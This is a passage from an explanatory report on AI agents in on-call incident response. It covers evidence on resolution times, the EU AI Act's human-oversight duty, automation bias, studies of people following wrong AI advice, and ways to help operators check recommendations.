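Most of these figures measure how quickly an agent produces a diagnosis. Users benefit only when the outage ends, which can take a long time even after engineers know the cause, as in many of the Microsoft Teams incidents.

Vendors publish some figures on how long incidents take to resolve. AWS says customers and partners who tried its agent before release reported up to 75% shorter resolution times and 80% faster investigations. "Up to" describes the best result, so the typical one could be much smaller. One customer, Western Governors University, resolved an incident in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AWS launches frontier agents for security testing and cloud operations*, which reproduces AWS's announcement. The university dealt with the incident only once, so the two hours was never measured.

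*A tale of two incident responses*, published by the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, reports that the company's assistant investigated an incident in 8 minutes, while the on-call engineer took 28 minutes to investigate the same one. This is a fairer comparison than one with an estimate, but it covers only one incident, which the company chose to write about.

None of these is a controlled comparison, in which incidents are randomly assigned to be handled with or without the agent. Without one, a team can't tell whether an improvement came from the agent or from easier incidents, better monitoring or new staff. Microsoft's studies of Triangle and StepFly covered more incidents, but they also reported results from ordinary use.

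A controlled comparison need not be large. Suppose a typical incident takes an hour and two thirds of incidents take between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes. A company would need about 630 incidents, half of them handled with the agent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in that time. The Kiro team could collect that many in under three months at 250 a month. About 65 incidents would be enough to detect a 50% reduction. The company would also have to record any harm the agent did, because one 13-hour outage could cancel the time saved in dozens of other incidents.

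### The EU's duty of human oversight

For most on-call agents, the company decides whether to require approval. The EU's AI Act could require human oversight of a few of them. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, including by overriding its output and stopping it, but it does not require a person to approve every action.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include cloud providers and data centres. A safety component is one that has a safety function or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The Act's introductory text gives fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres as an example. An agent that restores an online shop's checkout is therefore unlikely to qualify, but one that can switch off a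 data centre's fire protection might. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duty for uses on this list until 2 December 2027.

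## Reliance: whether operators catch wrong advice

Most deployed agents need an engineer's approval before they change a live service. The argument for this arrangement is that an operator approves every fix, so wrong advice does little harm. Suppose that at 02:15 the shop's recommender proposes rolling back the payment release, which is the wrong fix, and shows the operator an "Approve" button. Approval prevents the mistake only if four premises hold:

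- The operator sees the evidence.
- The operator can judge it.
- The operator has time to judge it.
- The operator refuses when in doubt.

### Where the argument for approval is weak

The operator may see only the evidence the recommender selected. A proposal to roll back would probably show the release time and a graph of failed checkouts, but might not mention the missing cache node. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) warns that engineers lose context when they join an incident after software has done much of the investigation. Operators can still open every dashboard, but a convincing proposal gives them less reason to.

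Operators also need to be able to interpret the evidence they see. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk at QCon San Francisco in November 2025, Reed describes a team that ran two versions of a service, one written in Java and one in Go. The Go version mishandled some data because it lacked a feature the Java version had, so the team had an AI tool copy the feature over. The team used AI because its members knew little Go, which also made it hard to review the result. The new code caused a second incident. Reed, who coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime, estimates that it made the outage two to three times longer but says this can't be proved.

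Checking a proposal is often easier than producing one, though, and operators have information that a model lacks. In *AI-Powered SRE for Autonomous Incident Response*, Dhawan, Madduri and colleagues discuss a tool that traces a failure to a cluster of machines the company shut down years ago, because the documentation still mentions it. An engineer who remembers the shutdown would reject that diagnosis. When nobody on the team can judge a proposal, someone has to find a person who can. Reed says a coordinator would probably have found a Go programmer if the team had mentioned that it was using AI.

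Operators have little time to check advice because users suffer in the meantime. On the same panel, Madduri describes agents that prepare a complete change overnight, so that the engineer who wakes up "becomes the approver, not just an operator". That engineer, still half asleep, has minutes to understand an investigation that the agents carried out. A decisive check can be quick, but it is hard to know which query to run. At the shop, one query shows that errors stayed at 0.1% for 13 minutes after the release, which is strong evidence against a rollback.

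Operators may also approve a proposal because they feel no doubt. Reed points out that a colleague's tone reveals how sure they are, while a model tends to sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. In a 2026 conference talk, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko asserts that people approve AI suggestions without checking them, but the slides cite no study for this. People can also be too sceptical. Researchers interviewed by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describe an experiment in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI tool's readings of X-rays. Refusing advice therefore helps only if operators refuse wrong advice much more often than right advice.

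### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, as the Amazon engineer did with advice drawn from an outdated wiki, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. If the shop's recommender proposes only a new cache node, the operator may approve it and never notice the retries. An approval step can't prevent this, because the proposal is sound and nothing prompts the operator to look for what it leaves out.

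Researchers described people's failure to catch wrong automated advice long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and the uncritical adoption of advice to how people divide limited attention. During an outage, an operator also has to brief managers, answer colleagues and watch the graphs. An obvious way to save attention is to spend less of it checking advice that is usually right.

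Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Reed, who summarises the paper for software engineers, gives the example of an autopilot that compensates for a faulty rudder. The plane flies straight until the autopilot reaches its limit and switches off, and the pilots must then take over a swerving plane without warning. An agent that kept restarting a leaking program could similarly hide the leak from an on-call engineer until restarts no longer helped.

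### Evidence from people who respond to incidents

The available studies of AI advice in real service outages have no control group. One of the largest covers KRCA, a diagnostic system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. *KRCA* (2026) reports that the average time to locate a root cause fell from 52 minutes before deployment to 11.8 minutes afterwards. KRCA named the right service and type of failure in 82% of 483 emergencies. Because the average time covers all incidents, it doesn't show what engineers did in the roughly 87 emergencies that KRCA got wrong.

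Relying on models too much was also a central concern in interviews with 25 security practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Interviews can't show how often people miss an error, though.

An experiment at Google comes closer to measuring this. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, had security analysts write the final summary of past incidents. The analysts started from a blank page for half the incidents and from a draft by Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, for the other half. The analysts reported correcting at least minor factual errors in 44 of 75 drafts, a count that leaves out any errors they missed. They also had the whole ticket in front of them and were not trying to end an outage. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could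 be due to chance.

Randomised trials of IT administrators show that AI advice can help overall. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, gave 181 freelancers sign-in and device problems in a simulated company. Those with Microsoft's assistant averaged 6.97 out of 11, against 5.18 for those without it, and needed about 30% less time for the same accuracy. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, report larger gains among 162 administrators who worked with an agent on access rules. Microsoft ran both trials on its own products. The overall scores also combine tasks where the advice was right with any where it was wrong, so a large benefit from good advice could hide harm from bad advice.

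### What people do when the advice is wrong

To measure how often people catch wrong advice, researchers must know which advice is wrong. Some of the clearest experiments that meet this condition come from medicine, where clinicians, like operators, make urgent decisions from incomplete evidence.

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

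The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was correct and 76.1% when the advice for three of the cases contained errors. If those three cases account for the whole difference, the physicians were right in about 62% of them. Training evidently didn't protect them fully, though they didn't follow every error. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

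Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) compared people's judgments with and without AI help in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 nurses each rated how concerned they were about ten patients. Sometimes they saw only the patient's data, and sometimes they also saw an algorithm's prediction of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, or both. Reed reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The tool was a prediction algorithm, not a language model, but the result shows why average performance isn't enough to judge an adviser.

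Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

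People are better at catching wrong advice in some other tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers caught most of its mistakes and gained more accuracy from its right advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. They assessed each case requirement by requirement, which may have made errors easier to spot. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. When the model's answer was wrong, people who saw it adopted it more often than not. An outage can resemble either task, depending on whether the operator has a specific fact to check or has to weigh a whole diagnosis.

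### How better advice can weaken the check

Suppose a recommender makes 100 recommendations, 15 of them wrong, and operators reject 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They apply 6 wrong fixes and 76.5 right ones, or 82.5 in total. The recommender then improves to 97% accuracy, and operators come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors. In the table, they are assumed to still reject 10% of the right recommendations.

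| Per 100 recommendations | 85% accurate, operators catch 60% of errors | 97% accurate, operators catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 15 | 3 |
| Errors that operators catch | 9 | 0.6 |
| Wrong fixes applied | 6 | 2.4 |
| Right fixes applied | 76.5 | 87.3 |
| Share of applied fixes that are wrong | 7.3% | 2.7% |

The shop now applies fewer wrong fixes and more right ones, which is what matters to its customers. But the approval step is much weaker, because operators now approve 80% of wrong recommendations, up from 40%. They also reject about 16 right fixes for every wrong one they catch, up from about one, so approval may now take more time than it saves.

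The weaker check becomes dangerous if the remaining errors are more harmful. A better recommender may eliminate obvious mistakes first and leave plausible ones that operators don't question until after they cause damage. If each remaining error does more than 2.5 times as much harm as the average error did before, total harm rises even though the number of wrong fixes has fallen.

Suppose many runbooks go stale when the shop moves its services to new machines, and the recommender's accuracy drops back to 85%. If operators still catch only 20% of errors, they will apply 12 wrong fixes per 100 recommendations, twice as many as when the recommender was equally accurate but they trusted it less.

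A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations and adopted 81.6% of right ones. At those rates, reviewing 100 recommendations from the 85% accurate system would stop about 5 wrong fixes and 16 right ones. The review is worthwhile only if applying a wrong fix does at least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

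### Losing the skill to judge

Operators can reject a wrong diagnosis only if they know the system well. Palcuie recognises that Claude's advice to add servers is mistaken because he has often seen lost caches produce the same graphs. He expects a new colleague would believe Claude immediately.

Palcuie calls this the learning problem and says he hasn't resolved it. An engineer who approves a rollback that Claude suggested may learn little from the outage. Junior engineers miss the easy incidents they would otherwise learn from, so they are unprepared for a major incident that the model can't fix. Senior engineers are affected too, because a small team has a strong incentive to remove the cause of a fault that keeps waking them, and that incentive weakens if an agent handles the alerts.

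Reed's talk traces the same concern to Bainbridge. Manual skills deteriorate when people don't use them. The first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned by doing the work by hand, and their successors may never acquire those skills. InfoQ adds that automation takes over the routine work first, so the incidents left to people are increasingly unusual and difficult.

These warnings are plausible, but none of the practitioners measured operators' skill before and after they started using a recommender. The nearest evidence is about dependence. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), some software engineers said they would put off work until their language model was available again. Operators can't wait during an outage, and the model may be down too, as when Claude fails and Palcuie has to repair it without its help.

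The main counterargument, which Palcuie himself makes, is that routine on-call work is a burden worth removing. He calls on-call "a tax we levy on humans", taken from their sleep, attention and relationships, because systems can't yet run unattended. On-call work does train engineers, but being woken at 03:00 and again at 04:30 is a harsh way to learn. If a model could handle the obvious rollbacks, engineers could spend their time preventing whole classes of incident, which is also what gets them promoted.

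A company can remove most of this burden and still train its operators by setting aside part of the time saved for practice. For example, if an operator handles 50 one-hour incidents a year and an agent takes over the 45 easiest, the operator could spend two hours a month practising on simulated outages and still save 21 hours a year. Practice can happen during the day and cover the rare failures that matter most. But someone has to schedule it, whereas operators used to get this training automatically from real incidents.

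### Ways to help operators judge advice

#### Linked evidence

Linking each claim to a live measurement makes checking quicker, which should reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations have this effect when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. At the shop, a link to the error graph would let the operator see in seconds that errors didn't rise until 02:08, while a link to 40 pages of logs would help little.

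People can still overlook evidence when a recommendation is prominent. In the experiment by Morey and colleagues, the notes on patient data had very little influence when a prediction appeared beside them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Reed concludes from the study that AI is safer when it gathers evidence than when it supplies conclusions. However, accurate predictions also produced large gains, which operators would lose if a recommender never stated a conclusion. A compromise is to show the evidence before the proposed action.

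#### Step-by-step reasoning and rival hypotheses

The best experiment on listing possible causes found that the format encouraged people to settle on one too soon, although it should help operators avoid this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. For the ranked-list format, the table counts only the model's first choice.

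| Format | Model right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Readers may accept the first choice in a ranked list because they assume the model has already weighed the alternatives. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain because the model was right more often in that format. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the model's correctness was the same across formats. In another study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning after a misleading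 answer did not undo the harm.

Neither study tested a list of possible causes that included the evidence that would distinguish them. For example, the shop's recommender could show that errors should have started at 01:55 if the cause was a bad release, or at 02:08 if it was a lost cache. The operator could then check when the errors started rather than just accept the ranking.

#### A test that would refute the advice

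The recommender's output can also include a finding that would show the advice is wrong. A proposal might read, "Roll back the payment release unless machines running the old version fail just as often." The operator then knows which query to run, and working that out was the main difficulty in judging advice quickly.

The studies above didn't test this format, so the case for it rests on evidence that people check better when checking is easy. The format also depends on a good test. "Do not do this if there was no release" is a weak one, because the proposal passes whenever there was a release, whether or not that release caused the outage. Ordinary code could run a better test and show the result beside the proposal, so that a tired operator can't skip it.

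#### The operator's own guess first

Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. At the shop, the operator would write down a suspected cause, then see the recommender's. If the two differed, the operator would have a reason to investigate before pressing "Approve".

This takes time and can backfire. Researchers interviewed by MIT IDE found that people's overconfidence in their own information was the main reason they made poor use of AI in a fact-checking task. An operator who has written down "customer demand" might defend it even when the recommender correctly identifies the cache as the cause. The extra minute is easiest to justify before irreversible actions, such as deleting data.

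#### Practice drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. The shop could replay the 02:10 outage with a recommendation to add servers and see whether the operator rejects it. The paper reports no trial of these drills, so it is unclear how much they improve performance in real incidents.

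Drills must include correct advice as well as wrong advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of whether people catch errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise, an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

A team also needs more than a few drills to learn its catch rate. If operators reject 9 of 15 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 80%. Operators are also likely to be more suspicious when they know they are in a drill, so they will probably catch more wrong advice than they would in a real outage at 02:10. Planting wrong advice in real outages would give a more realistic figure but could prolong them. A safer option is to mix old incidents, some with wrong advice, into the proposals that operators review during the day.
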